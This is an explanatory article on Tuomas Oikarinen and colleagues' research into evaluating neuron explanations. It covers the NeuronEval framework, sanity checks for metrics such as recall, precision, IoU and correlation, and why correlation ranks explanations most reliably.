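# Tuomas Oikarinen's work on evaluating neuron explanations

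## How a neuron explanation is scored

A neuron explanation is a short text, such as "dogs" or "words about calculation", that describes which inputs activate one small part of a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, long wrote these explanations by hand after looking through the images or sentences that activated a neuron. This was laborious, and since 2017 they have built programs that write explanations automatically. Many of these programs return an explanation for every neuron, including neurons that respond to nothing a person could easily name, so a separate method is needed to check whether an explanation is right.

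Tuomas Oikarinen has worked on both writing neuron explanations and checking them. After an undergraduate degree at MIT, Oikarinen began a PhD at UC San Diego under Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, with the stated aim of making neural networks safer and more reliable. An early result was *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a program that describes neurons in image networks. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a collection. It then records how strongly a neuron activates on the same images and gives the neuron the word whose ratings best match its activations. The program needs no labeled images, and it described the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in under four minutes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), also from Oikarinen and Weng's group, describes a way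 to rebuild a trained network so that each neuron in one layer represents a named concept.

A wrong explanation does harm when someone acts on it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays using a neuron labelled "lung opacity". If the neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images, a doctor who trusts the label will trust a diagnosis based on which hospital took the X-ray.

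### Two vectors and a metric

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared the tests researchers had been using and found that nearly all of them are versions of one calculation, which they named NeuronEval.

The calculation starts from a unit, any part of a network that gives one number per input. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel of an image network, a direction in activation space (a weighted sum of many neurons), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activity into more readable pieces. The explanation is the text being tested, and the probing dataset is the set of inputs used to test it.

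The evaluator runs every input of the probing dataset through the network and records the unit's activations in a list called the activation vector. (A channel produces a map of values for each image, and evaluators usually take the average or the maximum.) A second list of the same length, the concept vector, records whether the explanation applies to each input, as 1 or 0, or the probability that it applies, as a number in between. With human raters, an entry can be the share who agreed that the concept was present. A formula called the metric then turns the two lists into one score. The higher the score, the better the explanation accounts for what activates the unit.

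Evaluations in this form differ in their metric, probing dataset, source of concept labels and granularity. The labels can come from paid raters, an existing labelled dataset, a model's predictions, or the prompts used to generate the images. The granularity determines whether each entry in the vectors stands for a whole image, a single pixel or a single token (a word or piece of a word).

The inputs used to test an explanation must be different from the inputs used to write it. CLIP-Dissect, for example, returns the best match out of 20,000 words, and that word will fit the images it was chosen on partly by luck. Only a test on new images can show how much of the fit was luck. When Oikarinen and Weng tested a later method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), they held back 20% of their images for the final scoring.

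### The formulas, and a neuron for pets

Several common metrics work only with yes-or-no values. Evaluators usually count some top fraction of a unit's activations, say the top 5%, as strong and treat the rest as off. They round the values in the concept vector at 0.5. Three counts are then enough to compute these metrics. Let A be the number of inputs that strongly activate the unit, C the number that fit the explanation, and B the number that do both.

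- Recall = B / A, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the explanation.
- Precision = B / C, the share of inputs fitting the explanation that strongly activate the unit.
- IoU (intersection over union) = B / (A + C − B), the overlap of the two groups divided by everything in either.
- F1 = 2B / (A + C), the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

IoU and F1 look like rivals, but each determines the other. Adding 1 to IoU gives (A + C) / (A + C − B), and so

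2 IoU / (1 + IoU) = 2B / (A + C) = F1.

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so choosing F1 over IoU changes the size of the scores but never which of two explanations scores higher.

Pearson correlation works on the raw activations and needs no cut-off for "strong". For n inputs with activations aᵢ and concept values cᵢ,

correlation = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c).

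The correlation between a unit's activations and a concept's presence runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the inputs that activate the unit more than average are also the inputs where the concept is more present than average.

Oikarinen and colleagues compare three of these metrics on a probing dataset of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit activates only on pets, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The explanation "dog" has the concept vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), "cat" has (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), "pet" has (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

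| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 (3 of 3) | 0.5 (3 of 6) | 0.5 (3 of 6) |
| pet (correct) | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) |
| dog | 0.67 (2 of 3) | 1 (2 of 2) | 0.67 (2 of 3) |
| cat | 0.33 (1 of 3) | 1 (1 of 1) | 0.33 (1 of 3) |

"Animal" has the same recall as the correct explanation, "pet", while "dog" and "cat" have the same precision as "pet". Of the three metrics, only IoU ranks "pet" alone at the top. F1 must do the same, with scores of 0.8 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat", 1 for "pet" and 0.67 for "animal". Correlation on the same vectors is 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". It is undefined for "animal" because six identical entries have a standard deviation of zero, so the probing dataset would need at least one picture without an animal to give "animal" a correlation score.

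This problem extends beyond the small example. Oikarinen and colleagues designed two checks for it, and 13 of the 18 metrics they tested do not clearly pass both.

### Three evaluations that look unlike each other

Perhaps the most common way to test an explanation is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the text fits them. The score is the share that fit, B / A, which is recall. The formula ignores images that don't activate the unit, which reduces the labeling needed but also lets overly broad explanations score well. For example, the top images for the pets unit are two dogs and a cat, so raters would correctly agree that "animals" fits all three.

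Oikarinen's early human studies were of this sort. For CLIP-Dissect, two evaluators looked at the ten most activating images for each of 500 random neurons and answered yes, maybe or no. With "maybe" counted as half, the descriptions scored 0.655 on average. A larger study followed on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, with three raters per neuron and a scale from 1 to 5. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions averaged 3.57, and words drawn at random averaged 2.61. That gap is good evidence that the descriptions beat random words on the top ten images, but it doesn't show how well they fit the tens of thousands of other images in the collection.

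Oikarinen and Weng noticed this at the time. They also sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a neuron's activations, and found that the descriptions matched images in the top 0.1% well, while images further down were often only slightly related to them. In their later comparison of methods, Oikarinen and colleagues list the CLIP-Dissect study as measuring only approximately recall, because raters judged the ten images as a group and not one by one.

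Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, needs no raters at test time. It uses Broden, an image dataset that Bau's team built with concept labels on individual pixels. Their program stretches a channel's activation map to the size of the image, marks the places where activation is in the channel's top 0.5%, and compares the marked pixels with those labelled, for instance, "dog". Here each pixel is one entry in the vectors, the labels come from the dataset, and the metric is IoU. Bau's team counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold looks very low partly because IoU is limited when the program marks far fewer pixels than the concept covers. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the program marks only 0.5%, IoU is 0.1 even when every marked pixel lands on the concept.

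In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in a language model and had it write an explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 that explanation along with new excerpts, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, computed on a sample that was half strongly activating text and half random text. This procedure is called simulation, and it involves an implicit form of labelling. A predicted activation, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is in effect a guess at how far the explanation applies to that token, so the predictions make up a concept vector with a model as the source.

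GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and made the predictions used to score them. Oikarinen and Weng argue in the linear-explanations paper that different models should do these two jobs, because a bad explanation can still score well if the writer and the predictor make the same mistake about a concept.

### Why recall and precision change places

"Recall" in some of these papers is "precision" in others, and both usages are correct. The definitions above treat the unit's activation as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, which is natural if the explanation is meant to predict the unit. One can also treat the concept as the truth and the unit as a detector for it. If the concept is "dog", a dog picture that doesn't activate the unit is a false positive of the explanation under the first view and a false negative of the unit under the second. Because false positives and false negatives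 swap, recall under one view is precision under the other.

A 2015 human study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported as precision what NeuronEval counts as recall. The group behind NeuronEval has used both conventions within a year. A December 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues defines recall as the share of concept inputs that activate the neuron, which is precision in NeuronEval. The safest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check the denominator. IoU, F1 and correlation are symmetric in the two vectors, so they are the same under either convention.

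### Two papers from 2026

Newer work fits the same form, which makes its scores easier to interpret. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) explains neurons in three open language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the method splits a draft explanation into separate meanings and then refines an explanation for each. It scores them with OpenAI's simulation method but uses a different predictor. A fine-tuned Llama model predicts activations from the explanation, which gives the concept vector, and the metric is Pearson correlation on held-out text.

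There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, in each of up to five refinement rounds, the program proposes eight candidate texts and keeps the one with the highest correlation on held-out text. The held-out text is therefore used to choose the explanation, and the paper describes no further test set. Refinement raised the average score in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.453 to 0.508, and some of that rise may come from picking the best of many tries. Second, Liu and colleagues describe collecting text that strongly activates each neuron for the probing dataset. If the held-out text comes from the same pool, the correlation covers only the upper end of the neuron's activation range.

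Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test explanations of neurons in image networks with a score they call the activation rate. They prompt an image generator with the explanation, run the generated images through the network, and measure the share that activate the neuron above a threshold, which only the top 1% of ordinary probing images reach. One neuron had a rate of 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for a candidate about small round whiskers, which they took as a sign that the second explanation was wrong.

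The activation rate is the fraction of images generated to fit the explanation that activate the unit, so it is precision with a generator as the source of the labels. Like precision, it doesn't penalize an explanation for omitting other things that activate the unit. For the pets unit, the explanation "dog" would get a perfect score even though it leaves out cats, because every image generated from that prompt would activate the unit.

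The headline figure needs a further correction because Ji and colleagues discard every explanation whose activation rate falls below the initial mean, then average the rest. Dropping below-average items raises an average whatever the quality of the method. On ResNet-50 their full method reached 86.29%, compared with 72.87% without this verification step and 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of words. Nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect therefore comes from discarding low scorers. Discarding doubtful explanations can be sensible, but a fair comparison would also report how many neurons were left without one.

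Some authors report several scores instead of relying on one. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports three: the mean activation on generated images, how well activations separate those images from unrelated ones, and the correlation on real images between activations and labels from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP.

### What the framework leaves out

A few evaluations measure how close an explanation is in meaning to a reference text, instead of comparing an activation vector with a concept vector. The CLIP-Dissect paper did this for neurons in the final layer of a classifier, where the correct explanation is known to be the name of the class. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the approach unreliable for neurons in hidden layers, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, or to a visual pattern with no name, has no single correct reference text.

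The larger omission is that NeuronEval covers only input-based explanations, which describe the inputs that activate a unit. It leaves out output-based explanations, which describe how the unit's activation affects what the network produces. The two can differ. For example, a unit in a language model might activate on opening brackets and make a closing bracket more likely later on. "Opening brackets" would then be a correct input-based explanation, but it wouldn't describe the unit's effect.

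Researchers test an output-based explanation by changing the unit's activation and observing the effect on the output, using separate metrics. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists these metrics as a separate category, alongside simulation, model-based classification and synthetic data. Oikarinen and colleagues focused on input-based explanations because most existing evaluations do, and because some units, such as directions that researchers define from labelled examples, have no direct effect on the output. They consider output-based explanations equally important, and think an ideal explanation would describe both what activates a unit and how the unit affects the output, possibly with a different text for each.

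## Two sanity checks and the metrics that fail them

In the pets example, recall gave a perfect score to the overly broad "animal", and precision gave one to the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Overly narrow explanations are especially likely for units that respond to several unrelated things, because the explanation may name only one of them. Oikarinen and colleagues built a test for each error. Each test takes a concept vector that is correct for the unit, damages it by a known amount, and checks whether the score falls.

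The missing labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow. Each positive label in the concept vector has a 50% chance of becoming 0. The extra labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad. All C positive labels stay, and each of the other n − C inputs has a C / (n − C) chance of becoming positive, which roughly doubles the number of positive labels.

For each unit k, the score difference is

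Δs(k) = average score with damaged labels − score with correct labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and check whether the score falls by more than 0.001. They call the share of units for which it does "Decrease Acc", which doesn't take into account how far the score falls beyond that threshold. A metric passes if its Decrease Acc is above 90% on both tests, for both real and simulated units.

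The idea comes from research on saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels behind a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and, in a separate test, trained a network on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal in both cases. Two established methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones.

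Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing such a check as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be good. Scores can also fail other checks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings common scores for sparse autoencoders and their explanations were similar for trained and randomly initialized language models. A unit in a random network may respond reliably to some word, so a high score for its explanation can be correct without being evidence that the network learned anything.

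### A unit active on 50 of 50,000 images

Suppose an ideal unit activates on exactly the 50 images, out of 50,000, that show its concept, which is about as rare as a single class in ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. With correct labels, the unit scores 1 on every metric in the table below. The missing labels test leaves about 25 labels, all on images that activate the unit. The extra labels test raises the total to about 100, half of them on images that don't.

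Accuracy and balanced accuracy are new here. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit and the labels agree. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating images and the accuracy on all other images.

| Metric | 25 labels left | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
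| Correlation | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Deleting half the labels creates only 25 errors in 50,000 images, so accuracy falls by 0.0005, which is too little to count. Adding 50 wrong labels lowers it by 0.001, which is right at the margin. Accuracy stays close to 1 because nearly all the images neither activate the unit nor show the concept. Even an explanation that fits no image would have an accuracy of 0.999. Balanced accuracy falls clearly when labels are missing, but it barely falls when wrong labels are added, because they affect only 50 of the 49,950 non-activating images.

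When the unit and the concept are both rare, the correlation between their yes-or-no vectors is close to B / √(A × C). That gives 25 / √(50 × 25) = 0.707 with missing labels and 50 / √(50 × 100) = 0.707 with extra ones, a fall of 0.293 from 1 in both cases. Rescaling correlation to run from 0 to 1 halves the fall to about 0.147, which is still far above the margin.

For any activation frequency γ (the share of inputs on which the ideal unit is active), accuracy falls by γ/2 on the missing labels test and by γ on the extra labels test. Balanced accuracy falls by γ / (2(1 − γ)) on the extra labels test. All three drops approach zero as the concept becomes rarer, whereas F1 always falls by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2. For a concept present in 10% of inputs, accuracy falls by 0.05 and 0.1, so it passes both tests easily.

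Oikarinen and colleagues simulated ideal units at five frequencies, from about one input in two to one in 10,000, and concluded that most of the failures occur because the metrics handle rare concepts poorly. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because their training encourages features to activate rarely.

### Results on real units

The experiments on real units cover eight settings. In six of them the correct concept follows from what the unit was trained to do:

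- the class neurons of two image classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for Places365, a collection of scene photographs;
- the concept neurons of a concept bottleneck model for bird photographs, and linear probes on CLIP that detect the same 112 bird concepts;
- the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens.

The other two settings use hidden neurons, 2,048 from a ResNet-50 and 512 from a ResNet-18. The table gives the average Decrease Acc over all eight settings.

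| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | | | |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | correlation without subtracting the means | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | area under the precision-recall curve, over all cut-offs on the concept values | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 2B / (A + C) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | B / (A + C − B) | 93.6% | 99.8% |
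| **Borderline** | | | |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with unit and concept swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| WPMI | concept probability on strongly activating inputs, less a penalty for common concepts | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| **Fail extra labels** | | | |
| Recall | B / A | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average accuracy on activating and other inputs | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | chance that an activating input has a higher concept value than another input | 95.0% | 59.2% |
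| Correlation, top-and-random | correlation on 25 top and 25 random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| **Fail missing labels** | | | |
| Precision | B / C | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | balanced accuracy with unit and concept swapped | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Inverse AUC | chance that an input with the concept activates the unit more than one without | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD (mean activation difference) | mean activation with the concept minus mean activation without it | 59.8% | 99.3% |
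| **Fail both** | | | |
| Accuracy | share of inputs where unit and concept agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation between ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Spearman, top-and-random | the same on 25 top and 25 random inputs | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Recall's 0% follows from its formula. Adding labels leaves A unchanged and can only increase B, so B / A never falls.

Precision's 46% is due to chance. For an ideal unit the figure is exactly 0%, because every remaining label is on an activating input and precision stays at 1. A real unit fails to activate on some of the labelled inputs, so precision on a random half of the labels can be slightly higher or lower, and it falls by more than the margin a little less than half the time. On the ImageNet class neurons, averaging over 100 random deletions instead of one removed some of this randomness, and precision's figure dropped from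 47% to 39%. Inverse AUC and MAD have much the same weakness, because they compare activations on inputs with the concept to activations on the rest, and a random half of the labelled inputs activates the unit about as strongly as all of them.

The two borderline metrics are inverse AUPRC and weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI). Inverse AUPRC passes on average with real units and fails in simulation only when the concept covers about half of all inputs. WPMI passes every simulation, but its Decrease Acc on extra labels was 0% in three of the eight real settings and at least 79% in the others. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty for common concepts, which the evaluator has to choose. If the penalty is too small, it barely lowers the scores of overly broad explanations.

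The results in the bird settings support the explanation that some metrics fail because concepts are rare. Each bird concept appears in at least 5% of the images, and several metrics that fail in other settings pass in these. AUC, inverse AUC and balanced accuracy all score above 90% on both tests in both bird settings, but recall still scores 0% on extra labels.

### Why top-and-random sampling changes the result

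Correlation over the whole probing dataset passes the extra labels test for 99.9% of units. On a top-and-random sample, like the one OpenAI used for its GPT-4 explanations, it passes for 60.3%. A practical reason for using such a sample is that neurons activate rarely, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability*, so a small random sample may not represent their behavior well.

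The samples in the test contained 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of a unit's activations and 25 random ones. If the explanation is correct, most of the top inputs have the concept, so a wrong label can lower the score only if it is added to one of the random inputs. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, the test adds labels to about the same fraction of inputs. The chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs gets a label is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or 2.5%. In the simulations at this frequency, the score fell in 2.7% of runs. On real units the figure was between 45% and 51%, about what a coin toss would give, in every setting except the two with birds.

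EleutherAI, a research group that also generates explanations automatically, likewise describes OpenAI's simulation scoring as "biased toward recall". Its example is a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every input that activates the feature, but also many that don't.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues had already found evidence of the practical effect in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took 300 of OpenAI's explanations with a correlation score of at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences, some built from words that fit the explanation and others containing text that activated the neuron. The mean F1 was only 0.56. They also showed how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the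 score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts that OpenAI's score used.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this gap to the bias of top-and-random sampling, but that bias can explain only part of it. In Huang's test, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. Half of the inputs that activated the neurons therefore didn't fit the explanations, which is the opposite of the error that overly broad explanations make. A likely reason for the low recall is that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, including weak ones that a sample of top activations leaves out.

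An evaluator can use extra top inputs and remove the resulting bias by weighting each sampled input to offset its higher or lower chance of selection. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper on human ratings, uses this kind of sampling.

### Generated images lack labels by construction

An evaluator who has no labelled pictures of polka dots can test the explanation "polka dots" on pictures made by an image generator. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a standard procedure. It generates images from the explanation, usually 50, and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary validation images as controls. Its two scores are a version of MAD and the metric that NeuronEval calls inverse AUC. *LINE* (2026), a recent method for explaining neurons in image networks, still uses both.

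The generated images are labeled positive and the control images negative. If the explanation is "dog", some control images may well show dogs but still get the label 0, so the concept vector has missing labels from the start. Metrics that fail the missing labels test are convenient here because missing labels barely change their scores. For the same reason, they can't penalize an explanation for being too narrow. The activation rate of Ji and colleagues has the same weakness.

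Kopf and colleagues checked their scores on 50 class neurons in each of four classifiers. The true class name had a mean AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had between 0.44 and 0.49. This shows that the method can tell a correct explanation from an unrelated one, which is much easier than telling a correct explanation from a narrower one. They also removed the true class from the control images and found that the scores hardly changed. They present this as a sign of reliability, but one would also expect it from metrics that fail the missing labels test.

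The evaluation of MAIA, an AI agent that explains neurons by running its own experiments, has a similar limitation. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a language model picks from a shared pool of image prompts the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the unit under a given explanation. The evaluators then compare the unit's average activations on the two sets of images. The explanation "dog" would do well for the pets unit unless cats were among the seven least likely prompts.

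Oikarinen and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data, then combine them into an F1 score. Huang and colleagues did this for text, using a language model to label the existing data, but human raters could supply the recall measurement instead. Another remedy is to fill in the missing labels by having a model label every image for the concept, including the controls.

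They also tried combining other pairs of metrics with a harmonic mean. Balanced accuracy paired with its inverse passed both tests in simulation and in the two real settings. AUC paired with inverse AUC passed in simulation but narrowly failed on hidden neurons, scoring 89% on the missing labels test. The part of the combined score that detects narrow explanations still needs properly labelled natural images.

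### How far the results depend on the set-up

Sanity checks can mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of Adebayo's random-weight tests depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes them on tasks designed to control for this. The label tests also depend on the data, as the bird settings show, but for metrics with closed formulas this dependence can be calculated.

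Errors in real explanations may not be random. Replacing "dog" with "poodle", for example, removes the labels from all other breeds, not from a random half of dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on the ImageNet classifier using WordNet, a database of broader and narrower categories. They replaced each concept with its largest subclass or its smallest superclass. Every metric stayed on the same side of the 90% threshold on both tests. They call the results essentially identical, which is true of correlation (100% and 99.6% on the extra labels test) but not of balanced accuracy, which rose from 0% to 65%. A real superclass can be much more than twice the size of the class, so it may add enough wrong labels for balanced accuracy to detect.

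Changing how many labels the tests added or removed had a similar effect. When the extra labels test tripled the number of labels instead of doubling it, balanced accuracy's score on the ImageNet class neurons rose from 24% to 64%, and accuracy's score rose from 63% to 99.9%. Accuracy scored 0% on the missing labels test at every setting. The five passing metrics stayed above 90% throughout.

The margin of 0.001 matters more, because with a margin of 0.0001 balanced accuracy passes both tests on the ImageNet class neurons, at 97% and 99.8%. For one ImageNet class, the formula gives a fall of about 0.0005 in the extra-labels test, which is more than the smaller margin but less than the larger one. Oikarinen and colleagues answer that a good metric should fall by at least some fixed amount however rare the concept is. F1 meets this requirement with any margin below 1/3, but balanced accuracy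 can't meet it with any margin, because its fall is too small when the concept is rare enough. This version of the test avoids an arbitrary margin, but it requires a formula for the fall, which they derived only for the metrics that work with yes-or-no values.

The pass mark also applies to averages, so a metric can pass despite weak results in some settings. Three of the five passing metrics fell below 90% in at least one setting, although Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing on the project page as reaching 90% in each. On the class neurons of the Places365 classifier, F1 and IoU reached only 56.8% on missing labels, and AUPRC reached 84.4%. Only correlation and cosine similarity were above 90% on both tests in all eight settings.

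The cut-off for strong activation may explain the low F1 and IoU. Suppose it marks only five images as strong and the concept covers 100. Even if all five show the concept, F1 is 10 / 105, or 0.095. Removing half the concept labels lowers it only to about 5 / 55, or 0.091. This expected drop is so small that chance often reverses it, and F1 behaves almost like precision.

The results on hidden neurons, in contrast, are biased toward F1 and IoU. Nobody knows the correct concept for these neurons, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the class or superclass with the highest IoU. Because that concept was chosen for its high IoU, randomly corrupting its labels will nearly always lower its score. F1 and IoU scored at least 99.8% on both tests for these neurons. Without the two hidden-neuron settings, their averages on the missing labels test are 91.6% and 91.5%, which still narrowly pass.

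## Choosing among the metrics that pass, and what they miss

Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass both label tests, so their scores fall when someone damages a correct explanation. To choose an explanation, a researcher also needs a metric that ranks the correct one above hundreds or thousands of wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each metric does this on units whose correct explanation they already knew. Most of these units were output neurons, such as the neuron an image classifier uses to predict "goldfish".

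### Ranking right explanations above wrong ones

They scored every unit against every candidate explanation. With 1,000 class neurons and 1,000 class names, this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They then sorted the pairs by score and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, treating the correct pairs as the ones to find. They call the result meta-AUPRC, since AUPRC is also one of the metrics under test. Meta-AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every wrong pair, and about 0.001 in this example if the order is random. All units share one list, so a metric's scores also have to be comparable across units.

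The experiment covers ten settings. Four use an ImageNet classifier, either with its 1,000 class neurons alone or with 400 extra units for broader categories (superclasses). Each version appears once with the dataset's own labels and once with SigLIP's estimated labels. Two settings use the class neurons of the Places365 classifier, with both kinds of labels. The last four use the bird concept neurons, the CLIP bird probes, and the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Where a metric needs a cut-off or another parameter, Oikarinen and colleagues chose the value that worked best on a random 5% of the units and reported results on the rest.

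| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes | Classes and superclasses | Classes and superclasses, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.699 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.643 |
| MAD | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.127 |
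| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.576 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

Correlation has the highest average and ranks in the top three in every setting. Spearman correlation does badly in almost all settings because most inputs neither activate the unit nor fit the explanation, and its score depends largely on the order of those inputs.

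On the ImageNet classes alone, recall, precision, F1 and accuracy all score 0.9989. Every class has the same number of images, so C is the same for every explanation. A given cut-off also marks the same number of images as strong for every neuron, so A is constant too. These metrics depend only on B, so they rank the million pairs in the same order.

Adding superclasses lowers recall's score from 0.999 to 0.083, but correlation's only to 0.940. Every image of a golden retriever is also an image of a dog and of an animal, so for the "golden retriever" neuron, "dog" and "animal" have recall at least as high as the correct explanation. The extra labels test showed the same weakness, but here the choice is between real categories.

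Precision scores much better, at 0.859, even though it fails the missing labels test. The mix of units probably raises its score. Precision can wrongly favor an overly narrow explanation only on the 400 superclass units, whereas recall can wrongly favor an overly broad one on nearly all 1,400. So a metric that failed a label test can still be unreliable even if it scores well in this experiment. Recall also does well when no candidate contains another. In the GPT-2 settings, where each explanation is a single token, it scored 0.975 and 0.995, slightly above F1.

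AUPRC scores higher than correlation in all three settings where SigLIP supplies the labels: 0.987 to 0.974 on the ImageNet classes, 0.751 to 0.703 on the classes and superclasses, and 0.867 to 0.833 on Places365. This may be because AUPRC uses only the order of the concept values, so it is less affected when SigLIP's probabilities are generally too high or too low. But the source of the labels matters more here than the choice among passing metrics. Replacing the dataset's labels with SigLIP's lowers correlation's score from 0.940 to 0.703 on the classes and superclasses, while the passing metrics differ by at most 0.056 with SigLIP's labels.

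F1, IoU and AUPRC need a cut-off for strong activation, unlike correlation. In this experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues could tune the cut-off on units with known concepts, which someone studying hidden neurons doesn't have.

For the same reason, nobody can run this experiment directly on ordinary hidden neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, and caution against relying too heavily on the ranking. Training pushes an output neuron to match one label, but a hidden neuron has no such target and may respond to several unrelated things.

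### Why cosine similarity is unsafe

Cosine similarity comes a close second to correlation, but it has a flaw that the averages hide. Its formula is

cosine = Σ aᵢcᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²).

Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting the mean from each vector. Without that step, a unit's average activation affects the score.

Suppose every activation of the pets unit rises by 1, from (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1). The unit still separates pets from other animals perfectly. But the cosine for "pet" falls from 1 to 0.89, while the cosine for "animal" rises from 0.71 to 0.95, so the wrong explanation now scores higher. A unit that is always somewhat active looks similar to any concept that is always present.

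When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird concept neurons, cosine's meta-AUPRC fell from 0.899 to 0.044, and no other metric's score changed. The added constant doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its bias. Cosine did well in the main experiment partly because class neurons have low average activations. An ImageNet classifier's 1,000 outputs sum to 1 on every image, so they average 0.001, and subtracting the mean, as correlation does, changes little. Hidden units can have much higher averages, so correlation is the safer choice.

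Pairing metrics with opposite weaknesses also worked fairly well. On the ImageNet classes and superclasses, AUC paired with inverse AUC scored 0.898, and balanced accuracy paired with its inverse scored 0.889. Both beat F1 but not correlation. A combination's score can also depend heavily on where the labels come from. Recall combined with inverse AUC scored 0.889 with the dataset's labels but 0.008 with SigLIP's. Oikarinen and colleagues tried the combinations in only these two settings, which is too little evidence to prefer any of them to correlation.

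### How much a finite dataset can establish

Even a good metric gives only an estimate, because the probing dataset is a sample of all the inputs the unit might receive. Yan and colleagues worked out how large the error can be. They treat explaining a neuron as machine learning in reverse, since it means searching for a concept that matches an existing neuron rather than training a network to match a human concept. This lets them adapt standard results on how well a trained network performs on new data.

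Their main theorem limits the error for all candidate explanations at once. For accuracy, with n inputs drawn at random and N candidates, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error of every candidate's score ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

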